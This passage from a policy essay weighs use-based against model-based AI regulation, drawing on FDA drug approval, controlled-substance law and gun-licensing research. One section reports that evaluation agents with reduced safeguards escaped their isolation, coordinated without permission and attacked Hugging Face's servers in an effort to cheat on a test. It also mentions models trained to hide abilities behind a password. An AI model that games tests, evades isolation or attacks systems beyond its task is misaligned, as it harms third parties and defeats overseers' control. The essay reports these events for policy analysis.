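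There are commercial interests on both sides of this argument. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the 2023 licensing proposal, and a licence requirement could protect those companies from new competitors. Howard noted the proposal's connections to OpenAI and Google at the time. Investors in start-ups, and companies that distribute open-weight models, would gain if no licence were required.

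### Capture by interest groups

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve a group with a stake in its decisions instead of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2023 that AI companies' lobbying for licences could itself be seen as capture. Ball worried more about capture by groups other than AI companies. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), Ball imagined what would happen to an agency created by SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

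In Ball's story, the agency's job is to prevent catastrophes, but none happens, so its staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask politicians for help. The agency has no authority over schools, but it regulates the models the parents use. Under pressure, it re-examines the developers' safety certificates and finds grounds to object in a vague standard such as "reasonable assurance". Legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers. The version of the bill that Ball discussed would also have let the agency extend its own reach by changing the threshold at which it regulated fine-tuned models.

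But a teachers' union could get what it wants without a model regulator by asking the legislature to restrict AI tutoring, which would be a rule on use. Professional groups may find use rules easier to exploit, because each can concentrate on the uses that threaten its members. Ball's story is a good reason to give any AI agency a narrow purpose and no power to widen its own scope, but it doesn't show that an agency for models would be worse than one for uses.

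A reader commented under Ball's essay that without an agency, politicians would respond to the first big scandal with something broader and worse. Something like this happened after Mythos Preview appeared. The White House intervened over the model's deployment without specific legal authority or a concrete threshold, and Transformer quotes Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Will Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) also describes an administration that had strongly favoured innovation moving towards ad hoc licensing.

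Ball's position has changed. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were proposing rules for large developers as companies, whatever models they were building. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (Foundation for American Innovation, May 2026), Ball wrote that the state would of course have a major role in AI, and that national security agencies would have part of that role. Ball still objects to how the government has used its influence. Ball explains that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). If a model would earn $1 billion evenly over 20 weeks, a four-week delay costs its developer $200 million. Ball has joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), and so now also has a commercial interest in the question.

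### Harm without a user

Use-based regulation assumes that a person decides to cause the harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a model may acquire dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, while its developer is training it. Customers usually can't detect such a tendency, and may be its victims. A rule about how to use a model responsibly makes little sense if the danger is that the model will defraud its users.

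In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. No OpenAI model had previously solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible because of faults in the test. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work on long tasks by themselves. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities, but meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

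According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

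Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the Hugging Face incident the next day. OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot and says that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed."

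METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, which also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details. They relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so their numbers are approximate. Even so, they and OpenAI both reported that the agents cooperated without permission and attacked another company.

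Criminal law fits such a case badly. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only when someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A supporter of use-based regulation could answer that OpenAI was the user. Its staff started the test and reduced the safeguards, so a court could consider whether they were careless, and OpenAI could afford to pay for damage on this scale. But compensation would not be enough if the next group of agents disabled a hospital network, or did more damage than any company could pay for.

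Howard's statement that a model can't do harm unless someone uses it is still literally true, because OpenAI was running these models. But a developer has to run a model to test it, and often to train it. OpenAI found that its agents had already evaded their restrictions during training runs in May and June, sending one another messages and reaching the internet. Development therefore involved use and carried its own risks. A rule limited to sales would also have missed the problem, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule on how developers isolate and monitor the models they are still working on might have helped.

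Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, instead said in the first statement on the incident, from OpenAI (2026), that AI safety required openness and broad access to AI for defenders everywhere. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it also had some evidence for this view, since its staff had used open-source models to work out what the attackers had done. Broad access helped with the response, though it would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who ran one without proper isolation could then cause a similar accident.

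## What does drug regulation show about approving a model before sale?

People who want AI models approved before release most often compare the models to medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was studying a process that would hold back risky models until they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton also wanted an FDA-style system. A separate American law also limits who may make, handle and possess drugs such as morphine and heroin, and that law is the closer comparison for a rule on holding model weights.

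### From laboratory to pharmacy

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests. Before it gives the drug to people, it must apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. In phase 1 trials, researchers usually look for a safe dose in 20 to 100 volunteers. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, they typically assign 300 to 3,000 patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results.

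The company then submits all its evidence, and a team of FDA experts takes 6 to 10 months to decide, according to *Certified Safe*. The company has to show that the drug is safe and that it works, rather than the FDA having to prove that it is dangerous. Since no drug is harmless, the agency weighs the benefits against the risks, and accepts side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a sleeping pill.

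The FDA and the company agree beforehand on the end point, which is what a trial will measure. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains that some trials use a surrogate end point, a quicker measurement that stands in for the one that matters. For example, researchers may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives.

Approval comes with a label that lists the drug's uses, doses and risks, and the company may promote the drug only for those uses. After the launch, doctors, insurers and manufacturers report suspected harm, and the FDA also searches health records for signs of it. The FDA can require new warnings or withdraw its approval, but the AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. Companies carry out almost all drug recalls voluntarily, because selling a drug known to be dangerous would ruin their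 reputation and expose them to lawsuits.

### Laws written after disasters

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the company had falsely called it an "elixir", which meant that it contained alcohol. A law passed the next year required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

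That law kept thalidomide off the American market. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but *Certified Safe* counts only 17 cases in the United States. Some Americans took the drug because the company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigation", which needed no permission.

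Congress closed that gap in 1962 by requiring permission for trials on people. An AI law that covered only sales would leave a similar gap, since a developer could give an unapproved model to thousands of chosen testers. Congress also gave the FDA 180 days to review an application, and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pursuing drug companies over prices and exaggerated claims for years, and had already written a bill when the thalidomide disaster won him the votes to pass it. After an AI disaster, legislators might also pass whatever bill was ready, even if it would not have prevented what happened.

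### What approval costs

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated that a new drug takes about eight years to get from its first human trial to approval, and that about one in eight drugs that enter trials is approved. They put the cost of each approved drug at $2.6 billion, including the cost of failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public data on 63 newer drugs and found a median cost of about $1 billion. Companies would do some of this testing without a regulator, so the approval requirement accounts for only part of the cost.

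In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much the 1962 law had harmed patients. He found that companies had introduced about 40 drugs a year with new active ingredients in the dozen years before the law, and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. His statistical model, based on the size of the market for drugs, predicted that without the law the number would have stayed near 40. After subtracting what patients saved by not buying useless drugs, Peltzman concluded that the law hurt them about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

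Critics replied that the number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, before the law passed. It also fell in countries that hadn't changed their laws in the same way. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where regulation was lighter. The law therefore probably caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it.

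The critics also questioned whether the missing drugs would have worked. The FDA reviewed some 3,400 products introduced between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 30 per cent ineffective. Peltzman thought doctors soon stopped prescribing new drugs that didn't work, and found little sign in sales figures that patients had wasted much money on them. But a doctor who sees a patient recover often can't tell whether the drug was responsible, which is why researchers run controlled trials.

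### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a bad drug or delay a good one. The painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks. A study led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States by the time its maker withdrew it in 2004. But if a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, delaying it by two years leads to 10,000 deaths. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and can sue, while nobody can identify the people who died waiting for a good one.

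How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on how much harm would come from approving a bad product and how much from rejecting a good one. By convention, a drug trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the figure that would minimise total harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, it was 24 to 28 per cent, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that fails. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent.

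By the same reasoning, an AI authority should demand much stronger evidence about a model that might help someone start a pandemic than about one that might help students cheat. It would also have to weigh the harm that delay could cause. If a model that finds security holes is held back, those holes may stay open longer, and criminals may find them first.

### Doctors decide how to use an approved drug

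The FDA controls which drugs companies may sell, but doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never assessed. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) found that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were for such purposes, and that most of those prescriptions had little or no scientific support.

This freedom is less risky because the doctor has a licence to lose and knows who the patient is. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA has not been strict enough. AI has few equivalents, since someone who wants a chatbot's help usually only has to open an account. A developer that sells a model only to vetted customers comes closer to a prescription system, but people can download and run an open-weight model without anyone vetting them.

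### Controlled substances

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts dangerous drugs into five groups, called schedules, by how likely people are to abuse them and whether they have an accepted medical use. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, so hardly anyone except approved researchers may have it. Morphine and fentanyl, in Schedule II, are also very dangerous, but hospitals need them, so doctors may prescribe them under strict rules. Some cough medicines with a little codeine are in Schedule V, which has the lightest rules.

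Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors that handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records and store the drugs securely. A patient with a prescription doesn't need to register. Anyone else who possesses a controlled drug commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first federal offence.

A model that is very good at finding security holes is more like morphine than heroin, because defenders need it. An AI law modeled on the rules for morphine would let registered companies hold the weights if they guarded them and recorded who had access.

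Registration is only useful if someone acts on the records. Drug distributors reported their shipments of opioid painkillers to the DEA throughout the American opioid epidemic, but the government did too little to stop excessive shipments. The records, which *The Washington Post* obtained in 2019, showed that companies had supplied 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Some small towns had received far more than their residents could have needed.

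Punishing drug users has been expensive and has achieved little. In 2019 American police made about 1.5 million arrests for drug offences, nearly nine in ten of them for possession. The Pew Charitable Trusts compared US states in 2018 and found no statistically significant link between how many people a state imprisoned for drug offences and its rates of drug use or overdose deaths. This comparison can't prove that prison has no effect, but a large effect should have been visible.

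Portugal stopped treating possession of small amounts of drugs as a crime in 2001, though it remained illegal. Hughes and Stevens (2010) found that slightly more adults reported using drugs afterwards, while problematic use and drug-related deaths fell. Portugal expanded treatment at the same time, so the change in the law may not have caused these falls. Oregon removed criminal penalties for possession in 2021 and restored them in 2024, after overdose deaths had risen sharply. But Zoorob and colleagues (2024) found no link between the change in the law and the deaths after accounting for the spread of fentanyl through the state in the same period.

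This evidence is only a moderate argument against punishing individuals for keeping a copy of a banned model. Many drug users are addicted, and prison doesn't cure addiction. Hobbyists who can't legally keep one model can usually switch to another, so a ban might deter them more easily than drug laws deter drug users. But the ban would be harder to enforce, because deleting one copy of a model leaves all the others, whereas seizing heroin removes it from the market.

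### Which AI products could an authority approve?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, brought together experts on medicines and AI to consider whether AI needed its own FDA. It concluded that the question was too crude. FDA-style approval suits a particular application, such as software that screens job applicants, because an authority can test whether the software does its job and whom it harms, but a general-purpose model has too many uses to test.

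AI Now Institute also wants developers to prove that their products work. This makes sense for the screening software, because an employer can't easily tell whether the applicants it rejected would have been good at the job. The applicants didn't choose the software and may not know the employer used it. Proof of effectiveness is less important for a model that writes code, since a programmer can run the code to check whether it works.

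The strongest argument from drug regulation for approving models before sale is that approval requirements produce knowledge. Drug companies learned much of what they know about how drugs work because they couldn't sell them without evidence. An AI company decides for itself what its red-teaming should look for and what counts as passing. If it had to convince an outsider before selling a model, it would have more reason to invest in better tests.

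Funding an outside regulator is a problem, however, because the money may come from the companies it reviews. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that company fees fund 65 per cent of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend them. An AI authority funded by fees from five to ten frontier developers would depend heavily on each of them.

For general-purpose models, the AI Now Institute suggests looking to financial regulation, where regulators consider how one bank's failure could spread to others. American policy may be moving in that direction, though for different reasons. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government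 supervision.

### A detailed plan for frontier models

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic about approving the models themselves. Its proposed scheme borrows the idea of clinical trials from the FDA and most of its procedure from aircraft certification. The scheme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have to approve each project's move from one phase to the next.

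| Phase | What the developer does | What the authority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the model and reports how much computing power it will need | Whether the project needs certification |
| Before training | Predicts the model's abilities and describes its safety and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Tests unfinished versions and plans the final tests | What the finished model must prove |
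| Showing compliance | Runs the tests and argues that the model meets each requirement | Whether the developer may deploy it, and on what conditions |
| After deployment | Repeats tests and reports accidents | Whether to suspend or withdraw permission |

The predictions are the most original part. Before training, the developer would estimate the model's scores at several points during training, with a margin of error. If the model did much better than predicted, the developer would have to revise its estimates and might need stronger security. In an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the authority could stop the run. Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, because they would risk a pause if they guessed too low and pay for security they don't need if they guessed too high.

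During training, the developer and the authority would write a list of requirements for the finished model. Each requirement should be specific enough to test, and together they should cover every serious danger. The authority would have full access to the model and would repeat some of the developer's experiments, without revealing in advance which ones. Training takes months anyway, so doing this work at the same time would reduce the delay.

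*Certified Safe* rates twelve practical problems with its own plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the plan can't succeed without much more work. Two of these are that nobody knows how to write a list that covers every serious danger, or how to prove that a model meets each item on it. A third is that a company might secretly use an uncertified model internally. The other two are the risks that dangerous models will need less and less computing power, and so fall below the threshold, and that the process will make the United States lose its lead in AI.

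The system the United States adopted in June 2026 was much weaker. President Trump's executive order let developers volunteer their models for up to 30 days of government review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that the order might still have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, because developers were holding models back for evaluation even though nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. The FDA differs in that respect, because it agrees with a company before a trial on the end points, the outcomes used to judge the drug.

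### A molecule and a model

A developer may retrain a model after release, and users connect it to new tools, whereas every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule. An authority could require new tests after each important change, but it couldn't foresee every tool. Test results may also be less reliable for a model than for a drug, because a molecule behaves the same way whether or not a researcher is watching. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and researchers have trained models to hide an ability until someone enters a password. An authority could test a model with a hidden ability thoroughly and still miss it.

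Tests could easily miss rare harms even if a model behaved normally during them. Suppose a drug kills a proportion p of the people who take it. The chance of seeing no deaths among n patients is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If nobody dies in a trial of 3,000 people, researchers can be fairly confident only that the drug kills fewer than 1 in 1,000. The FDA can accept that uncertainty because each failure kills only one patient, and because it can act when reports of deaths come in. Similarly, a million harmless test conversations with an AI model would not rule out a rate of 3 harmful ones per million, or 3,000 in a billion. If one of those led to a catastrophe, withdrawing the model afterwards would be too late. The real risk could also be higher, because attackers keep trying until something works, and a random sample of conversations would contain few attempts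 like theirs.

*Certified Safe* quotes Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) as saying that approval regulation works with large samples and well-defined risks, and that AI offers neither. It also takes from them an argument for approval, which is that drug companies behave well towards the FDA because they will need its permission for their next product. AI developers would need an authority's permission even more often, because their models soon become outdated.

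But the same short product life makes delay more expensive. A drug patent lasts 20 years, and American law can add up to five more to make up for time lost to testing and review. An AI model has no such protection, and a six-month review could outlast its lead over competitors. The loss would be smaller if competitors had to wait as well, but foreign developers might not have to.

Drugs and dangerous AI models differ most in who bears the risk. A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, so the FDA can weigh the two for the same group of people. With a dangerous AI model, the customer benefits and strangers may be hurt. Drug regulators face a similar problem with antibiotics, because heavy use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people, but trials of a new antibiotic mainly measure what it does for the patient. FDA approval is therefore a poor guide to dealing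 with harm to strangers, which is the kind of harm that best justifies controlling AI in advance.

A trial can measure a danger to strangers if the question is narrow enough. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study of whether its GPT-4 model helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students and randomly assigned them to use the internet with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. The accuracy of a written plan is a surrogate end point, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill. A sample of 100 people is also too small to detect a small effect, and GPT-4 is far less capable than today's models.

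An authority could still require trials of this kind for a short list of severe dangers and approve a hosted model that passed. Participants should use the model in the form customers will get. If the developer planned to publish the weights, that would mean testing the model with the safeguards removed.

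## What does firearms law show about who may buy and keep a model?

Drug approval depends mainly on the product, whereas gun control depends much more on the buyer. A hunting rifle with no defects can be safe with one owner and deadly with another, and testing the rifle can't show which owner is dangerous. A model that finds security holes poses the same problem. Lawmakers have responded with rules on who may sell guns, who may own them and which kinds are legal to own, and researchers have measured some of the results.

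### The layers of American gun law

Anyone in the business of making, importing or selling guns in the United States needs a federal licence. Manufacturers and importers must put a serial number on each gun, and dealers must record who buys it. If police find a gun at a crime scene, the federal firearms agency, the ATF, asks the manufacturer where the gun went and follows the records to the first retail buyer. The records usually end there, because private owners don't have to record later sales and Congress has forbidden a national register of ordinary guns.

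Before selling a gun, a licensed dealer must ask the FBI to check the buyer's record. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, the check normally takes minutes, but if the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the dealer can complete the sale. In 2015 a man who should have failed the check bought a pistol this way and killed nine people at a church in Charleston.

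The check is meant to find people the law bars from having guns. They include people convicted of a serious crime or of domestic violence, people under certain restraining orders, and people a court has committed to a psychiatric hospital. The bar covers possession as well as purchase, so a barred person who inherits a gun commits a crime by keeping it. In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the bar for people under domestic violence orders.

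Machine guns have stricter rules. Since 1934 owners have had to register them and pay a $200 tax on each transfer, which was about the price of a machine gun at the time. In 1986 Congress banned private owners from buying newly made ones. They may still keep and trade machine guns that were already registered, which now sell for tens of thousands of dollars because the supply is limited. Police forces and the military can still buy new ones.

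### Countries where every owner needs a licence

American adults may own a gun unless a rule bars them. In Britain and Australia, people must first persuade the police that they have a good reason to own one, such as farming or target shooting. Britain also banned almost all private handguns after a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996.

Australia changed its gun laws in 1996, after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur that year. Under the National Firearms Agreement, the states required a licence for every owner and registration for every gun, and they stopped accepting self-defence as a reason to own one. They also banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and the government bought about 650,000 guns from their owners and destroyed them.

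Licensing can keep guns from dangerous people only if the police know enough about the applicants. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, and one of them legally owned six guns. New South Wales has since limited most owners to four guns and began buying back the rest in November 2026 (The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026), published before the buyback began). The new restrictions affect up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 licence holders, according to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026). As of late October, no other state had joined the national buyback (The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026)).

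### Do permits to buy a gun reduce killings?

Some American states require a permit to buy a handgun, even in a private sale. The buyer applies to the police or another authority, which checks the buyer's record. Connecticut introduced such a law in 1995, and Missouri repealed its own in 2007.

To estimate what would have happened in Connecticut without the law, researchers have built a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted average of states without permit laws. They chose the weights so that the average closely followed Connecticut's gun homicide rate before 1995. Any later gap between the real and synthetic rates is the estimated effect of the law. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies of gun laws that used this method. In the first one on Connecticut, which covered 1984 to 2005, Rudolph and colleagues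 found that the law had reduced gun homicides by 40 per cent.

In *Does Gun Control Work?*, published in The American Conservative, Robert VerBruggen objected that this synthetic state consisted mostly of Rhode Island, where crime had surged soon after Connecticut's law took effect. A later study by McCourt and colleagues, using data up to 2017, found a smaller fall of 28 per cent. They also built synthetic versions of 32 comparison states, and none had a larger fall than Connecticut, according to Webster (2022), a co-author of the study. If the law had done nothing, Connecticut would have had the largest fall of the 33 states by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.

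McCourt and colleagues estimated that Missouri's repeal raised gun homicides by 47 per cent. But homicides without a gun also rose, by 18 per cent, and the repeal is unlikely to have caused that increase. Missouri also expanded the right to kill in self-defence in 2007, which may have added to the deaths.

In *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) tried to allow for national events, such as a recession, that might affect violent states more than peaceful ones. They compared Missouri with states that had lower gun homicide rates before the repeal, and separately with states that had higher rates. If such an event pushes the two estimates in opposite directions, the true effect lies between them. The estimates were 17 and 27 per cent, well below 47. This method can't remove the effect of another law that only Missouri passed. But after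 the repeal, more of the guns that police recovered from crimes came from within Missouri, and more of them had first been sold less than a year earlier. VerBruggen, who doubted the Connecticut result, found the Missouri data much more convincing.

Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared changes in gun homicide rates in 48 states between 1976 and 2022. After states began requiring a permit for every gun, they had 18 per cent fewer gun homicides than expected, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 32 per cent. Background checks at the point of sale made no measurable difference without a permit requirement. Siegel suggests that permits work better because applicants usually have to appear in person at a police agency, which also searches state records that a federal check can miss. But states where killings are already falling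 may be more likely to pass permit laws, which would make the laws look more effective than they are.

*Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) looked only at people aged 15 to 24. It found benefits from Connecticut's licensing law and harm from Missouri's repeal of its own, but mixed results in Maryland and Michigan.

In January, the research organisation RAND (2026) published the last planned edition of its review of this research, which covers 207 studies. The table shows some of RAND's ratings, as reported in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). The last row instead comes from *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) by NRA-ILA, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm.

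| Law | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe storage of guns in homes with children | Fewer gun deaths among young people | Supportive (the highest rating) |
| No guns for people under domestic violence orders | Fewer killings of partners | Moderate |
| Background checks by licensed dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks on private sales | Fewer homicides | Moderate |
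| Permits to purchase | Fewer homicides | Limited |
| Bans on semi-automatic guns and large magazines | Unclear effect on violent crime | Inconclusive |

A low rating means that the evidence is weak, not that the effect is small. In RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020), "limited" meant that at least one sound study had found an effect and no equally good study had contradicted it. RAND rates checks on private sales above permits, while Siegel found the opposite, so the evidence doesn't settle which works better. Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that such questions are hard to answer because there are only 50 states, killings are statistically rare, and states often pass several gun laws at about the same time.

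Enforcement also varies. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that the number of background checks didn't rise in Washington or Colorado after those states began requiring them for private sales. In Colorado, many county law enforcement officials had said they wouldn't enforce the new law.

### The dispute over Australia's buyback

Australia had 13 mass shootings in the 18 years before the 1996 reforms and none in the ten and a half years after them. At the earlier rate, it would have had seven or eight in that time on average, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 2,000. That calculation assumes that one shooting doesn't make another more likely, though gunmen sometimes imitate each other. New Zealand kept most semi-automatic rifles legal, and it too had no comparable shooting between early 1997 and 2019. The reforms probably helped, but Australia's years without a mass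 shooting may also have been partly luck.

The effect on ordinary gun deaths is harder to establish, because they were already falling. *Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* found that gun homicides and gun suicides both fell at least twice as fast after the new laws. Baker and McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, projected the earlier trends forward and found that only gun suicides departed from them. In a study reviewed by Degli Esposti and colleagues, Bartos and colleagues compared Australia with a statistical composite of 28 other countries and found a fall in homicides but not in suicides. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* tested for a sudden break in the figures and found no large effect on either, but such a test can miss a gradual change.

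Some states had tightened their laws before 1996, which makes the effect of the 1996 agreement even harder to measure. Stuart Gilmour and colleagues argued that the 1991 changes had probably reduced gun deaths more than the agreement did (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Ramchand and Saunders, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, judge the evidence strongest for a fall in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. Even if they are right, nobody can say how much of the fall came from the buyback, because licensing, registration and the ban on semi-automatic guns were introduced at the same time.

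### How guns reach people who can't legally buy them

The federal background check doesn't apply to private sales. Surveys suggest that Americans get 28 to 43 per cent of their guns from someone other than a licensed dealer, according to *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*. Rostron (2016) adds that some regular gun sellers avoid the rules for dealers by pretending not to be in the business.

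A barred person can also ask a friend with a clean record to buy the gun. This is called a straw purchase, and it is a federal crime. Thieves also supply guns, and owners reported more than a million stolen between 2017 and 2021. In a federal survey of prisoners who had carried a gun during their crime, only about one in ten had got it from a shop or another retail seller. Checks at shops may be the reason the rest went elsewhere, so the survey doesn't prove that the checks are useless.

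Weak gun laws in one state can undermine stronger ones in neighbouring states, because traffickers drive guns across state lines. Strong laws can also help neighbouring states. Liu, Siegel and Sen (2022), in *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, found fewer gun deaths in states near one that required permits.

People can also make a gun at home. Companies began selling kits of nearly finished parts without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that a kit was not yet a gun. American police asked the ATF to trace about 1,600 such "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treated some kits as guns. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025, because the law covers anything a person can readily convert into a working gun. The Court noted that a beginner had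 turned one kit into a pistol in 21 minutes. It left open whether the rule could cover kits that need much more work.

A person with a 3D printer may not need a kit. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for printing a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the company to take them down, saying that posting them online might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. But people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies remained on other sites.

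Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the files were speech. It lost the early rulings, but in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. In 2020 the government moved most of these controls to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence before anyone posts certain ready-to-print gun files online. An appeals court let that change go ahead in 2021, and the files stayed available throughout the dispute.

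A ban on publishing dangerous weights would face the same problem once the first copy was out. But it would be more likely to prevent that first release, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, whereas a single hobbyist can design a printable gun.

### The same layers for AI models

Each layer of gun law has a possible counterpart for AI.

| Gun rule | What it is meant to stop | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
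|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer's licence | Sales that nobody can inspect | A licence to offer a dangerous model | People can share published weights without a dealer |
| Background check | Sales to people with dangerous records | Checks on customers | Few records predict who will misuse AI |
| Barred persons | Possession by people likely to do harm | No access to particular dangerous abilities | A bar on all AI would affect much of a person's life |
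| Serial number | Guns that police can't trace | A hidden mark in each licensed copy | Police may never find the copy |
| Safe storage | Theft, and use by children | Security for model weights | Thieves can attack from abroad |
| Machine-gun freeze | Growth in the most dangerous class | No new holders of the most dangerous models | Copies cost almost nothing |

The dealer's licence works better for hosted models than for guns, because a gun dealer sees most customers only once, while the provider of a hosted model can keep watching for misuse after the sale.

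Checks on customers work less well, at least for widely used products. Suppose a provider has 100 million customers, 100 of whom are planning mass murder. A check that flags 90 per cent of the dangerous customers and 1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 90 of the dangerous customers and about a million harmless ones. If only 10,000 scientists applied to use a biology model without its usual filters, the same check would flag about 100 harmless applicants, and officials could interview everyone flagged. This process would resemble a gun purchase permit, and gun research gives some reason to expect it to work better than a quick database search.

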